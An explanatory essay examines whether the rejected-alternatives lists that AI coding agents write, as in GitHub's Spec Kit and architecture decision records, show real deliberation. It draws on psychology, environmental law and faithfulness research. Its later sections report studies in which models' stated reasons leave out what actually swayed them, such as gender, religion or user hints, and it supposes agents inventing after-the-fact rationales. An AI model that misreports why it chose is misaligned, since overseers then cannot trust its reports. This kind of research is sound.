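GitHub released Spec Kit in September 2025 and says the toolkit works with 30 agents and has more than 96,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks. Stars indicate interest, but they do not measure how many teams use the toolkit or read the documents it produces. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes the division of labour this way: "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right."

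The full sequence in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* has nine commands. A team first writes a "constitution", a set of principles for the whole project. The agent then helps to specify the feature and clarify anything ambiguous, before it plans the design, breaks the work into tasks and writes the code. Rejected options enter at the planning stage, before any code for the feature exists. A guide to Spec Kit hosted by Mintlify describes the planning command in more detail:

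1. The agent fills in the technical context, such as the programming language, the storage and the performance goals. It marks anything it doesn't know as "NEEDS CLARIFICATION".
2. It checks the plan against the constitution. It must justify any violation in a table called "Complexity Tracking".
3. It researches the unknowns, compares technologies, and writes its decisions in a file called research.md.
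4. It designs the data model and the interfaces between components, then checks the plan against the constitution again.

The copy of this command in skills.sh's *speckit plan* gives the research file's format as "Decision", "Rationale" and "Alternatives considered". In a copy of the *plan template* from one user's project, the complexity table has the columns "Violation", "Why Needed" and "Simpler Alternative Rejected Because".

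Suppose the shop's constitution allows at most three services, and the agent plans a fourth to retry failed payments. The agent would have to record the violation and explain why the shop needs the new service and why the retries shouldn't go in an existing one.

Only the complexity table explicitly requires a reason for rejecting an alternative. It covers the fewest decisions, because the agent fills it in only when a plan breaks a rule in the constitution, and even then the agent has to address only simpler alternatives. The research file covers many more decisions, but the instruction for its last field is only to list what else the agent evaluated, so an agent could comply by naming two databases without saying why it rejected them.

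The command may also require alternatives to a choice that someone has already made. The agent's research task is to find best practices for each chosen technology, not to check whether another would be better. In GitHub's guide, the user tells the agent to build the example product with a Postgres database. If the agent then writes "Alternatives considered" for the database, it is explaining the user's decision, and in an honest entry it would say that the user made it.

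Spec Kit now has optional extensions that come closer to a real comparison. GitHub's *Spec Kit* page, at version 1.0.0, describes one for assessing ideas. The agent researches evidence for and against an idea, sketches possible solutions with their trade-offs, and helps the team decide whether to go ahead, seek clarification or drop it. Another extension separates assessing a bug from fixing it, because GitHub warns that an agent may jump from a bug report to a patch without validating the diagnosis. GitHub's summary of this extension calls for an evidence-based assessment but doesn't mention a list of rival causes.

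Independent developers have written similar instructions. skills.sh's *spec explore* includes a step called "Roads Not Taken", in which the agent writes one sentence on why a simpler option was not good enough. If it can't write that sentence, it must take the simpler option. This rule is stricter than Spec Kit's because a missing reason changes the decision, but it may rarely take effect, since a language model can nearly always produce such a sentence.

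Agents also make it easier to build an option instead of only arguing about it. Microsoft suggests having an agent write the same component in two programming languages, Rust and Go, to compare their performance. The team could then use the measurements to reject one version. This works for small components and measurable qualities, but two prototypes wouldn't show which design will be easier to maintain in five years.

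### What teams and models write in practice

A required field does not guarantee a useful entry. *Use Markdown Architectural Decision Records*, from the software project qunicorn-core, records the decision to adopt MADR but lists MADR as the only option considered. Another project's record of the same decision, on the code-analysis site Code Climate, lists several formats but omits their pros and cons, with a note that these are easy to work out.

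These two records are weak evidence about how teams treat important decisions. The choice of a template has few consequences, and MADR's code repository, *Markdown Architectural Decision Records*, includes a ready-made record of the decision to use MADR, which teams can copy. The two records do show that a record can follow the template's headings without containing a comparison. The note on Code Climate also reflects the common mistake of assuming that arguments obvious to the writer will be obvious to readers. The writer had just made the comparison, but a later reader would have to reconstruct the arguments and might arrive at different ones.

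Language models can produce records in the right format. *GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) describes a system in which several agents extract decisions from meeting transcripts, draft records in Nygard's format and correct their own drafts. The evaluation used transcripts of five real project meetings, which were informal and in which decisions were often implicit or mixed with other topics. Four senior architects reviewed the results, and fifteen students evaluated the drafts. The system captured most of the decisions the experts had identified, and participants found the drafts clear and useful. It also gave more stable results and followed the format more closely than a model given a single prompt, with or without examples.

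This small feasibility study provides little evidence about rejected options. Nygard's format has no field for them, so a draft could follow it and still omit every alternative the team had discussed. The system also had an independent source, a transcript of people making the decision. An agent that records its own design choice may have only its trace, which can omit options the agent never pursued.

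*Context Matters* (2026) evaluates ways to give a model context when it generates decision records. For rejected options, the most useful context would probably be material from the time of the decision, such as a discussion among engineers or the results of a failed prototype. A model with only the finished code can infer possible alternatives, but not which ones the team considered.

### Why a rejected option is useful later

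Heuer wanted analysts to compare hypotheses so that they would reach a better conclusion. Software teams have a further reason to record alternatives, even if the original decision was right. An engineer who later considers changing it can see what the team already knew about the other options. The Mintlify guide tells teams to write the research file for future developers, who will ask why the team chose one technology over another and whether they can switch now.

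Suppose the shop has another outage a year later, and a new engineer suggests switching provider. The record shows that the team decided against switching because it would take three hours. The shop has since set up a standby connection to a second provider, which can take over in five minutes, so the objection no longer applies. If nothing had changed, the record would have saved the team an hour of argument. Without a record, the team might repeat the whole discussion, or someone might remember only that the team had decided against switching.

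An agent could benefit from these records even more than an engineer, because an engineer can often ask a colleague about a past decision, while an agent in a new session may have no access to the conversation in which an earlier agent made it. Records can also help agents check later work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) studies whether models can find places where software violates a recorded decision. If the record includes conditions for reversing the decision, an agent that finds a violation can also check whether the decision still makes sense.

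A rejection reason can be useful later even if it played no part in the agent's choice. If switching provider takes three hours, the next engineer benefits from knowing that. But a reversal condition can mislead if it doesn't reflect the agent's actual reason. Suppose the agent says a longer outage would justify switching, when it actually ruled out the switch because its instructions forbade it to change suppliers. A longer outage would not lift that restriction, so an engineer who relied on the stated condition would reconsider the switch needlessly.

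### Upkeep and stale records

A decision record stays accurate longer than most documentation because it describes what a team decided on a particular date. Nygard tells teams to keep the record of a reversed decision, mark it as superseded, and refer to its replacement. But the facts behind a rejected option can change while the decision stands, and then nothing obvious prompts anyone to update the record.

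An engineer who knows about the shop's standby connection can see that the old reason no longer applies. An agent that reads the record but doesn't know about the connection may reject the switch again because it "takes three hours". Without the record, it might have checked how long a switch takes now. A stale record can therefore be worse than none, particularly if it is specific enough to sound reliable. Including the date and source of the reason would let the agent check the fact before relying on it.

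Reversing one decision can also undermine others. Nygard notes that the consequences of one record often become the context for later ones. If the shop changes provider, it may have to reconsider the thirty-second wait between payment attempts, because the new provider may allow faster retries. Marking the old provider decision as superseded doesn't change the record about the wait. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (2026) addresses the problem of finding out what a decision depends on.

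Spec Kit leaves much of this upkeep to its users. According to Plannotator's *GitHub Spec Kit Framework Profile*, a review by the makers of another tool, Spec Kit's guidance discusses several ways to keep specifications current but prescribes no single rule. GitHub's guide includes two commands that look for inconsistencies. One compares the specification, the plan and the task list with each other, and the other compares the code with all three. GitHub's description of these checks does not include the research file, where the agent lists the alternatives it considered, so the reason for rejecting one could become false without either command reporting it.

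Agents have made records much faster to write, but reading them still takes almost as long. Plannotator used Spec Kit on one example feature, the reliable delivery of automated messages between programs, and it produced a constitution, a specification, a checklist, a plan, a research file, a data model, interface descriptions, a quick-start guide and a list of 69 tasks. A reader who wants to know why the agent rejected an option has to search all of these for the reason. Nygard avoided this problem by asking for short records of significant decisions only, and *Architecture Decision Record*, on Martin Fowler's website, similarly recommends about one page, with links to any supporting material.

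Developers can reduce the effort of keeping records by choosing which rejected options to record, as well as which decisions. An option is most worth recording if someone is likely to propose it again and the reason for rejecting it could stop being true. Switching provider meets both conditions, because someone will probably suggest it at the next outage and the time it takes may change. If the agent also considered closing the shop for the afternoon, it can probably leave that out.

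## The case that the list is written to fit the decision

An engineer who looks up why the shop didn't switch provider last year learns something useful as long as the recorded reason is true. A manager who has to approve an agent's recommendation this afternoon usually wants more from the list, namely some sign that the agent weighed the options before it picked one. Sceptics doubt that a list can give that sign. Their argument runs like this:

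1. The agent often makes its choice before it considers any alternatives.
2. The agent that made the choice also writes the list.
3. A language model can write plausible rejected options at almost no cost.
4. Readers reward a deliverable for having a list.
5. Agents therefore hand over equally respectable lists whether their judgement was good or bad, and the list no longer helps a reader tell which it was.

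### How much a respectable list can tell a reader

A respectable list is a sign of good judgement only if it accompanies unsound recommendations less often than sound ones. Suppose that 80% of an agent's recommendations are sound, and it produces a respectable list for 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones. Of every 100 recommendations, 76 are then sound with a respectable list and 18 are unsound with one. A reader who sees such a list can be about 81% confident (76/94) that the recommendation is sound, barely more than the 80% before seeing it. If the agent produces a respectable list for only 30% of its unsound recommendations, the figure rises to about 93% (76/82).

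| Of 100 recommendations | Unsound ones have a respectable list 90% of the time | Unsound ones have a respectable list 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, with a respectable list | 76 | 76 |
| Unsound, with a respectable list | 18 | 6 |
| **Share sound, given a respectable list** | **81%** | **93%** |
| Sound, without one | 4 | 4 |
| Unsound, without one | 2 | 14 |
| **Share sound, given no respectable list** | **67%** | **22%** |

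These figures are invented, but they show the importance of how often unsound recommendations come with respectable lists. Improving the lists that go with sound recommendations would hardly help. Even if all of them were respectable, the 81% would rise only to 82%. Sending back every deliverable without a respectable list wouldn't help much in the first case either, because it would stop only 2 of the 20 unsound recommendations, along with 4 sound ones. In the second case, it would stop 14 of the 20 and the same number of sound ones.

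The calculation leaves out any effect of the list on the recommendation. If having to write the list makes the agent choose better, the 80% goes up, and the requirement may be worth having even though the list is weak evidence in any one case. The premises are reasons to think that the rate for unsound recommendations is closer to 90% than to 30%.

### When the choice comes first

Sometimes the user makes the choice for the agent, as when a Spec Kit user names the database at the outset. Even when the agent chooses, Spec Kit's research file puts the decision above the alternatives, so the model writes about the alternatives after it has written down its decision. This order doesn't prove that the agent chose before comparing the options, since it may have compared them earlier in its work.

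An early choice doesn't have to spoil the comparison either, since an experienced engineer may see the right answer at once and still examine the others fairly. The best evidence on whether the order matters comes from research on people. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and university tuition. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous, and others expected to justify them to another participant. Some wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and others wrote them down afterwards. Two scorers rated the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how many considerations a person took into account and how far the person connected them.

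| Who the participant expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views were unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Someone with liberal views | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Someone with conservative views | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people expected to justify their views to someone whose own views they didn't know, their thinking became more complex if they had not yet taken a position and less complex if they had. Taking a position made no significant difference to people who didn't expect to justify their views to anyone. The combination of having taken a position and having to defend it narrowed people's thinking. An agent is in a similar situation if it is told to justify its choice only after making it.

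Participants who knew their audience's views had the easier option of agreeing with them. Those who wrote their thoughts first moved their opinions towards the audience's. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher meant more liberal, they averaged 5.48 for a liberal audience and 4.36 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 for people who answered anonymously. An agent is often in a similar position, because it has a good idea of what its user wants to hear.

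The experiment is a limited guide to agents. More complex reasoning is not necessarily more accurate, and even the highest average complexity score was near the bottom of the scale. People also defend their positions partly to avoid embarrassment, and it is unclear whether anything comparable happens in a language model.

Later work supports the general pattern for people. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse, and Hall (2015) cites the review for the finding that accountability can either reduce bias or worsen it. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will face questions from an audience they respect and whose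 views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. A developer who adds "now list the alternatives you rejected" at the end of a task meets none of these conditions, while one who announces the requirement at the start meets at least the one about timing.

### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Psychologists have found that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices without noticing. This weakens the argument that the chooser should write the list because the chooser knows the reasons best. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why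 they had chosen it.

Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned later, they detected at most 26%. In the other trials they explained a choice they had not made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as certain, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, which could not have been the reasons for the original choice. Others clearly preserved the original reason, as when a participant praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph.

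This effect is called choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes it as widely replicated, not only with faces but also in consumer and moral decisions. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* gives evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people covertly detect some of the swaps they don't report, so the 13% may understate how much they notice.

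The experiment shows that a reader can't identify an invented reason by its confidence or detail, but not that people usually invent their reasons for real choices. Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility only as a radical reading of their results. Attractiveness is also unusually hard to explain, whereas an engineer who picked a database because it was twice as fast in a test has a definite fact to report. For agents, experiments that check whether a model's stated reasons affected its answer provide more direct evidence.

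A developer could have someone other than the chooser write the list, such as a second agent. That removes the chooser's blind spots, but the comparison still won't be fair if the second agent is told to justify the decision.

### What a plausible reason costs

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, collected 100 decisions that software developers had discussed on Stack Overflow and GitHub. They gave five language models each problem and the decision people had reached, and asked for the rationale. The models had played no part in the decisions, and all the discussions were more recent than the models' training data. The researchers compared the models' arguments with those of the human experts.

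They used three methods: a plain request, a prompt that took the model through advantages and disadvantages step by step, and a system of five cooperating agents. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Measure | Plain request | Step-by-step prompt | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the model's arguments that the experts had also given | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Recall: share of the experts' arguments that the model also gave | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
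| Share of all arguments rated helpful, though not given by the experts | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| Share of all arguments rated misleading | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Precision was low mostly because, with the plain request, the models wrote about 2.3 times as many arguments as the experts, so most of the models' arguments had no expert argument to match. The researchers rated an argument helpful if it was correct and supported the decision, even if it was not the main reason for it. In the paper's abstract, the 64 to 69% is a share of the arguments that the experts had not mentioned, but in the results it is a share of all the arguments. Among those the experts had not mentioned, 89 to 92% were helpful.

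The quality of the models' reasons supports the sceptics' argument. A model that had considered nothing could reproduce about two thirds of the experts' arguments and add others that were mostly correct. Readers therefore can't infer from a sensible reason in an agent's report that the agent weighed it before choosing.

Zhou and colleagues also found that only 16% of the rationales written after a plain request discussed any weaknesses of the decision. These models had no earlier choice of their own to protect, so the one-sidedness probably came from the request. When the prompt called for disadvantages, all five models supplied them. In one case, GPT-3.5 had claimed that running parts of a program as separate processes would use resources more efficiently, overlooking the overhead of passing data between them. With the step-by-step prompt, it took that overhead into account. The sceptics'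 second premise puts too much weight on who writes the list, because what the developer asks the writer to do also matters.

The study has two large gaps as evidence for the third premise. It had models give reasons in favour of a decision, not rejected options, and its models are old, the newest being from the generation of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0. Karan (2026), in *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, had four newer models describe design decisions based on code changes, and rated whether each description explained why the change was made. An invented reason would also satisfy that rating. Newer models are unlikely to find fluent justification harder than GPT-3.5 did, but the size of any improvement is unknown.

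Evidence is harder for an agent to supply than argument. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier studies of generated designs and finds that the decisions often lack explicit supporting evidence. *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) concludes from previous work that good design assistance depends heavily on what the model is told about the project. An agent can write "switching provider would take too long" without knowing anything about the shop. But it has to find or fabricate a log to write that the last test switch took three hours and cite the log that records it, and an engineer can catch a fabrication by trying to open the log.

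Readers also lose a sign of effort when an agent writes the comparison. They know that an engineer who hands over a careful comparison of four databases spent at least a morning on it, but an agent may have written one of the same length in seconds.

### Ways to fill in the form

Software architects made mistakes in such lists long before they had language models. *How to create Architectural Decision Records (ADRs)*, published on ozimmer.ch by Olaf Zimmermann, who also wrote the guide to MADR, describes eleven anti-patterns, or recurring mistakes, some with variants. The ones below are most relevant to rejected options. The examples from the shop are invented.

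| Anti-pattern | What the writer does | How it could look at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy Alternative | Lists an option that can't work in this situation | "Build our own payment network" |
| Fairy Tale | Gives a shallow justification, such as advantages without drawbacks | "Undo the release, because the old version worked" |
| Free Lunch Coupon | Omits the consequences, or gives only harmless ones | Doesn't mention that undoing the release removes a security fix |
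| Sprint | Considers one option, and only its short-term effects | "Undo the release" is the only entry |
| Problem-solution mismatch | Uses the record to sell a decision already made, though it doesn't solve the problem | Recommends the server upgrade planned for next month |
| Pseudo-accuracy | Adds up numerical scores for qualities that nobody can measure | Gives each provider a score for "independence" |

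Zimmermann illustrates the Dummy Alternative with a team that chooses the PostgreSQL database over writing its own database system because writing one would take time and effort. The reason is true, but the team doesn't record why it didn't choose another existing database. A dummy can also make the favoured option look better than a serious rival would.

The catalogue comes from one consultant's experience, and Zimmermann doesn't say how common each mistake is. He attributes some to good intentions and others to unethical behaviour, but the motive matters less to the reader than how easy the mistake is to spot. Anyone can spot a Sprint by counting the entries, and a Fairy Tale by checking whether any drawbacks are listed. The reader can recognise a Dummy Alternative only if they know enough about databases to see that nobody would seriously write a new one. The engineer at the shop would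 need to know that the release contained a security fix to recognise a Free Lunch Coupon.

### A problem statement that excludes the alternatives

A list of serious options can still fit a decision already made if the question is framed in a way that excludes the best alternatives. Disputes about this have a long history in American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study alternatives before they approve projects with major environmental effects, but it doesn't require them to choose any particular one.

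In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Seventh Circuit ruled on a dam that the city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to build across a creek. The dam would create a reservoir for the city and a neighbouring water district, and it needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps defined the project's purpose as supplying both users from a single source. It then compared the dam with other single sources and left out every plan to supply the two users from separate sources.

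The Corps' mistake was to adopt the city's requirement for a single source without testing it, a mistake it could have made even if every alternative on its list was genuine. A federal appeals court accepted that one source may well be best, but held that the Corps could not know this without looking. The landowners who sued had pointed to the obvious possibility of connecting Marion's treatment plant to an existing pipeline seven miles away, when the proposed reservoir was twelve miles away. The court ruled for the landowners and presumed that the Corps' failure was inadvertent. It also noted a conflicting decision in which another appeals court gave more weight to the applicant's own goals.

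The law has since become more favourable to agencies. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) reports that the White House council whose regulations *Simmons* cites has now rescinded its rules under the Act. Wedeking's *The U.S. Supreme Court Tames the NEPA Beast* (2025) quotes the current statute, which calls for a reasonable range of alternatives that are feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal". Whoever writes the purpose therefore still controls much of what the agency has to compare.

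In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer to agencies. Its decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* covers agencies' choices about feasible alternatives that fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*). Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) reports that courts have begun to uphold agency decisions that rest on narrower reviews. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 cases published after the decision in 2025 and put the agencies' success rate at 92%, though those cases involved many issues besides alternatives.

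An agency can still lose in court for defining a project's purpose too narrowly, as in *Simmons*, but it now has more room to argue that its list of alternatives was reasonable. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) describes a later ruling in which a federal court in Alaska found against the Forest Service. The agency had built assumptions about future growth into the project's purpose, which effectively settled the outcome and excluded reasonable alternatives.

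An agent takes its purpose from the user's request. If the shop's manager asks "which payment provider should we switch to?", the agent can compare five real providers fairly, with good evidence on each, and never consider staying with the present one. If the manager instead asks how the shop can keep taking payments during an outage, the agent might find that a standby connection is cheaper than any switch. The agent is even less to blame for leaving out options than the Corps was, because the manager asked about switching. But to judge whether the list was fair, a reader has to examine the question before the entries.

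### What readers reward

Of the four premises, the claim that readers reward the mere presence of a list has the least evidence. In ZIO's *How to review Architectural Decision Records (ADRs)*, Zimmermann observes from practice that reviewers sometimes skim a record or approve it without opening it. They also find it much harder to comment on what is missing than on what is there, because they first have to notice the gap and then work out what belongs in it. One of his students noticed that longer documents received fewer comments. These observations suggest that a bad list often escapes criticism, but they don't show that readers reward a list for being there.

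Many of the intelligence analysts Heuer described feared instead that discussing alternatives would weaken their argument. If they were right, an agent that lists serious alternatives could lose its reader's confidence, and the safest list would contain only weak ones. That would give the agent a reason to write dummy alternatives, but not the reason the sceptics give.

The argument doesn't depend on the list persuading readers, though. A developer who requires a list will usually reject deliverables that lack one, perhaps automatically, which rewards an agent for filling in the field regardless of what anyone thinks of the entries.

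A list also reveals more when somebody reads it closely. Suppose that 90% of unsound recommendations come with a list that looks respectable at a glance. If the engineer opens one cited source in each list, and this exposes two thirds of those lists, only 30% of unsound recommendations still have a respectable one. As long as the check rarely fails a sound recommendation, the engineer's confidence that a recommendation is sound after a clean check is about 93% instead of 81%. The opponents of the Marion dam read closely. They had a strong reason to look for a missing alternative and knew the area well enough to name one.

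The sceptics' conclusion therefore holds for readers who only glance at the list or cannot check it. Readers who can easily test the entries are an exception, especially when the entries refer to things they can look up.

### The defence of a tidied account

David Parnas and Paul Clements defended after-the-fact explanations in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986). They argued that no software team derives its design step by step from its requirements, because requirements are incomplete and change, and people make mistakes. They said the team should still write its documents as if it had, because later readers want to understand the program and have little use for a history of failed attempts. Mathematicians likewise publish a polished proof instead of the route by which they found it. Parnas and Clements also wanted teams to record the alternatives they had considered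 and why they rejected them.

This defence works well for an engineer who has to maintain or change the design. That engineer needs to know that the provider blocks fast payment retries, whether or not that fact decided the agent's choice. The defence also works for someone who reads the list for ideas or to check the recommendation against facts, just as someone reading a polished proof can verify each line without knowing how the mathematician arrived at it.

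The defence of tidied accounts works less well for a manager who uses the list to decide how far to trust the agent, or whether to have somebody repeat the investigation. The manager is relying on a record of what the agent did, and a tidied account is a poor guide to that. The defence also doesn't cover invented history. Parnas and Clements would let a team put its real alternatives in a better order, but "we tried a ten-second wait and the provider blocked us" is useless to the engineer if nobody tried it.

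## Whether the stated reasons decided the choice

A manager who reads an agent's list to judge how far to trust the agent needs the stated reasons to be faithful, meaning that they influenced the choice. Checking whether a reason is correct can't establish this, because a correct reason may have had no influence. Researchers instead change something in the task, run the model again and see whether its choice changes.

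### Faithful, true and persuasive reasons

Suppose the shop's agent rejects a switch to another payment provider because "it takes three hours". That entry could come about in four ways:

| | The three hours influenced the choice | The three hours played no part |
|---|---|---|
| **A switch does take three hours** | The agent would have recommended a faster switch | The agent ruled out the switch because its instructions forbid a change of supplier |
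| **A switch takes ten minutes** | The agent misread the record of the last test and rejected the switch for that reason | The agent made up the figure afterwards |

An engineer who wants facts about switching can time a switch to check whether the agent's stated reason is true. The manager needs to know whether that reason decided the choice, which timing a switch can't show. A true reason that played no part is the most misleading case for the manager because it passes every factual check. A false reason that decided the choice is easier to correct, since an agent that learns the correct time should reconsider.

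Whether a reason persuades is a separate matter, since people and language models can both give convincing reasons for choices they did not make.

Training can also make a model's stated reasons more accurate without necessarily making them more faithful, meaning closer to what decided the choice. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a Qwen3-8B model that decides whether to act or abstain and explains what kind of intervention the situation calls for. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised agreement between the stated kind and the correct one from 0.378 to 0.474. The paper warns that this gain is not evidence of more faithful explanations.

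*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation unsound if it cites a factor that did not influence the answer, and incomplete if it omits one that did. Its example of incompleteness comes from earlier work in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. When the candidates were a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations credited gender. Most cited skills and age, and one praised the older woman's likely experience. Experience may have influenced the choice, but it can't explain why the same older candidate usually lost as a man.

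### Removing the stated defect

A rejection reason implies a prediction. If the agent rejected an option because of a defect, it should look more favourably on the option without the defect. A researcher can test this as follows:

1. Save everything the agent could see, so that each rerun starts from the same position.
2. Rerun the unedited task many times to learn how often the agent picks each option anyway.
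3. Edit the material so that the rejected option no longer has the stated defect, and change nothing else.
4. Rerun the task in fresh sessions, so that the agent can't see its earlier answer.
5. Repeat the reruns with an irrelevant edit of the same length in the same place.

If the agent picks the rejected option much more often after the relevant edit than after the irrelevant one, the stated defect probably influenced the choice. Each version needs repeated runs because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness.

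In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used 30 responses per version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code that picks a random number. The misleading names of the code's two inputs caused the error. The model made it in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

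In the payment example, the agent said it ruled out a provider outage because the status page listed no incident. A researcher could edit the page to list an outage starting at 14:02. If the agent then blames the provider in most runs, the lack of a listed incident probably helped decide the original diagnosis.

The option of switching provider needs more care, because the agent gave two reasons for rejecting it: a switch takes hours, and the provider is not at fault. Suppose the researcher edits each fact separately and then both together, with 30 runs for each version. These invented results show how often the agent recommends switching:

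| | Provider not at fault | Provider at fault |
|---|---|---|
| **A switch takes hours** | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| **A switch takes five minutes** | 1 of 30 | 25 of 30 |

Changing only the switching time raises the count from 0 to 1, but the same edit raises it from 2 to 25 when the provider is at fault. A researcher who made only the first comparison might wrongly conclude that the time was irrelevant. Either reason was enough to reject the switch, so the other was still sufficient after one was removed. An unchanged choice therefore doesn't prove that a reason was unfaithful.

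This happens often in systems with strict rules, where researchers can calculate exactly which reasons suffice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family denied public housing under two American rules, one limiting assets and one excluding owners of a suitable home. A model's explanation mentions only the assets, but if the family reduced them and reapplied, it would still be denied because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems studied, fixing any one reason alone would not have reversed the decision in at least 95% of denials with two or more separate reasons. The models were explaining decisions made by rules, not their own, but the same logic applies to an agent that has several grounds for rejecting an option.

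A researcher can remove all the stated defects of the rejected option at once. If the agent's choice stays the same, something it didn't list was enough to decide it, such as a hidden instruction or an advantage of the chosen option. If the choice changes, the researcher can restore each defect by itself to see which ones are enough to make the agent reject the option.

### A direct test of rejection reasons

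Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, applied this test to rejection reasons. Rastogi reviewed earlier studies and found none that had supplied a fact the model itself had listed as missing. Six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions by choosing among four or six candidates, each with a short profile. The models then named another candidate as ruled out and listed what its profile lacked.

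In one case, Llama-3.1-8B ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, and the model switched to that film. It did not switch when the added sentence was irrelevant but of similar length, or when either sentence was added to the profile of a film the model hadn't mentioned.

The results over all 1,264 questions were much less clear. Each row below compares two edits and counts the questions on which only one of them led the model to choose the edited candidate.

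| Models and candidates | Edits compared | Only the first edit worked | Only the second edit worked | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four candidates | Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both in the rejected profile | 25 | 7 | Yes |
| Three other models, four candidates | The same | 10 | 6 | No |
| The original three models, six candidates | The same | 32 | 15 | No |
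| The original three models, six candidates | Irrelevant sentence in the rejected profile or in an unmentioned one | 36 | 9 | Yes |

The first row is the best evidence that the reasons mattered, but the effect is small, with a net difference of 18 out of about 380 questions, or roughly 5%. The last row is the strongest result statistically, but it doesn't show that reasons mattered, because the added sentence was irrelevant. That sentence changed the choice more often when it was added to the profile of the candidate the model had ruled out. This candidate was usually the runner-up, so edits to that profile may be more likely to change the choice. Without irrelevant edits for comparison, researchers could mistake this effect for evidence that a stated reason was faithful.

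The relevant and irrelevant sentences also differed in how naturally they fitted the profiles. In the third of questions where the two fitted most similarly, the effect in the first row was no longer significant. In 17% of the responses that could be checked, Rastogi's first scoring program recorded the model as choosing a candidate it had just rejected. These errors would have produced two extra significant results. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original choices.

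In about 32% of the specific rejections, the stated reason was that the profile lacked a fact it actually contained. A reader could catch these false reasons by checking the profile, without any reruns.

The models in this experiment were small, had all the evidence in the prompt, and answered in a single step. No published study appears to have run the same test on the rejected options in an agent's deliverable.

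### Planting an influence

Removing a defect tests a reason the agent gave. To look for reasons it left out, a researcher can add something to the task that shouldn't affect the choice, such as a user's preference, and compare the answers with and without it. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the addition, the explanation is incomplete.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this method well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which examined chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises the finding that text suggesting a particular answer shifted the models' answers significantly, while their reasoning never mentioned that text. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if the answer changes with the suggestion and the reasoning never mentions it,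 the written reasoning can't be the only route from the question to the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) extended the work to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Luo and colleagues, it found that hints often influenced these models too without the models mentioning them. Luo and colleagues applied the same measure to two newer models, using 2,000 factual questions with hints such as a user's remark that they liked one of the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned it about 23% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 12% of the time, after a correction for answers that would have changed by chance.

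Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion made this measure worse. When a hint still changed the answer, Qwen named the hint in about 2% of cases and Gemma never did. The instruction improved another measure, which compares how much each part of the prompt affected the answers with how often the explanations credited that part. A developer who tells an agent to disregard the manager's preference may therefore reduce that preference's influence, but when it still affects the choice, the agent's report is less likely to mention it.

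Ordinary facts, like planted hints, can change a model's decision without appearing in its stated reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. When the sentence changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications that were identical except for religion, the model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts.

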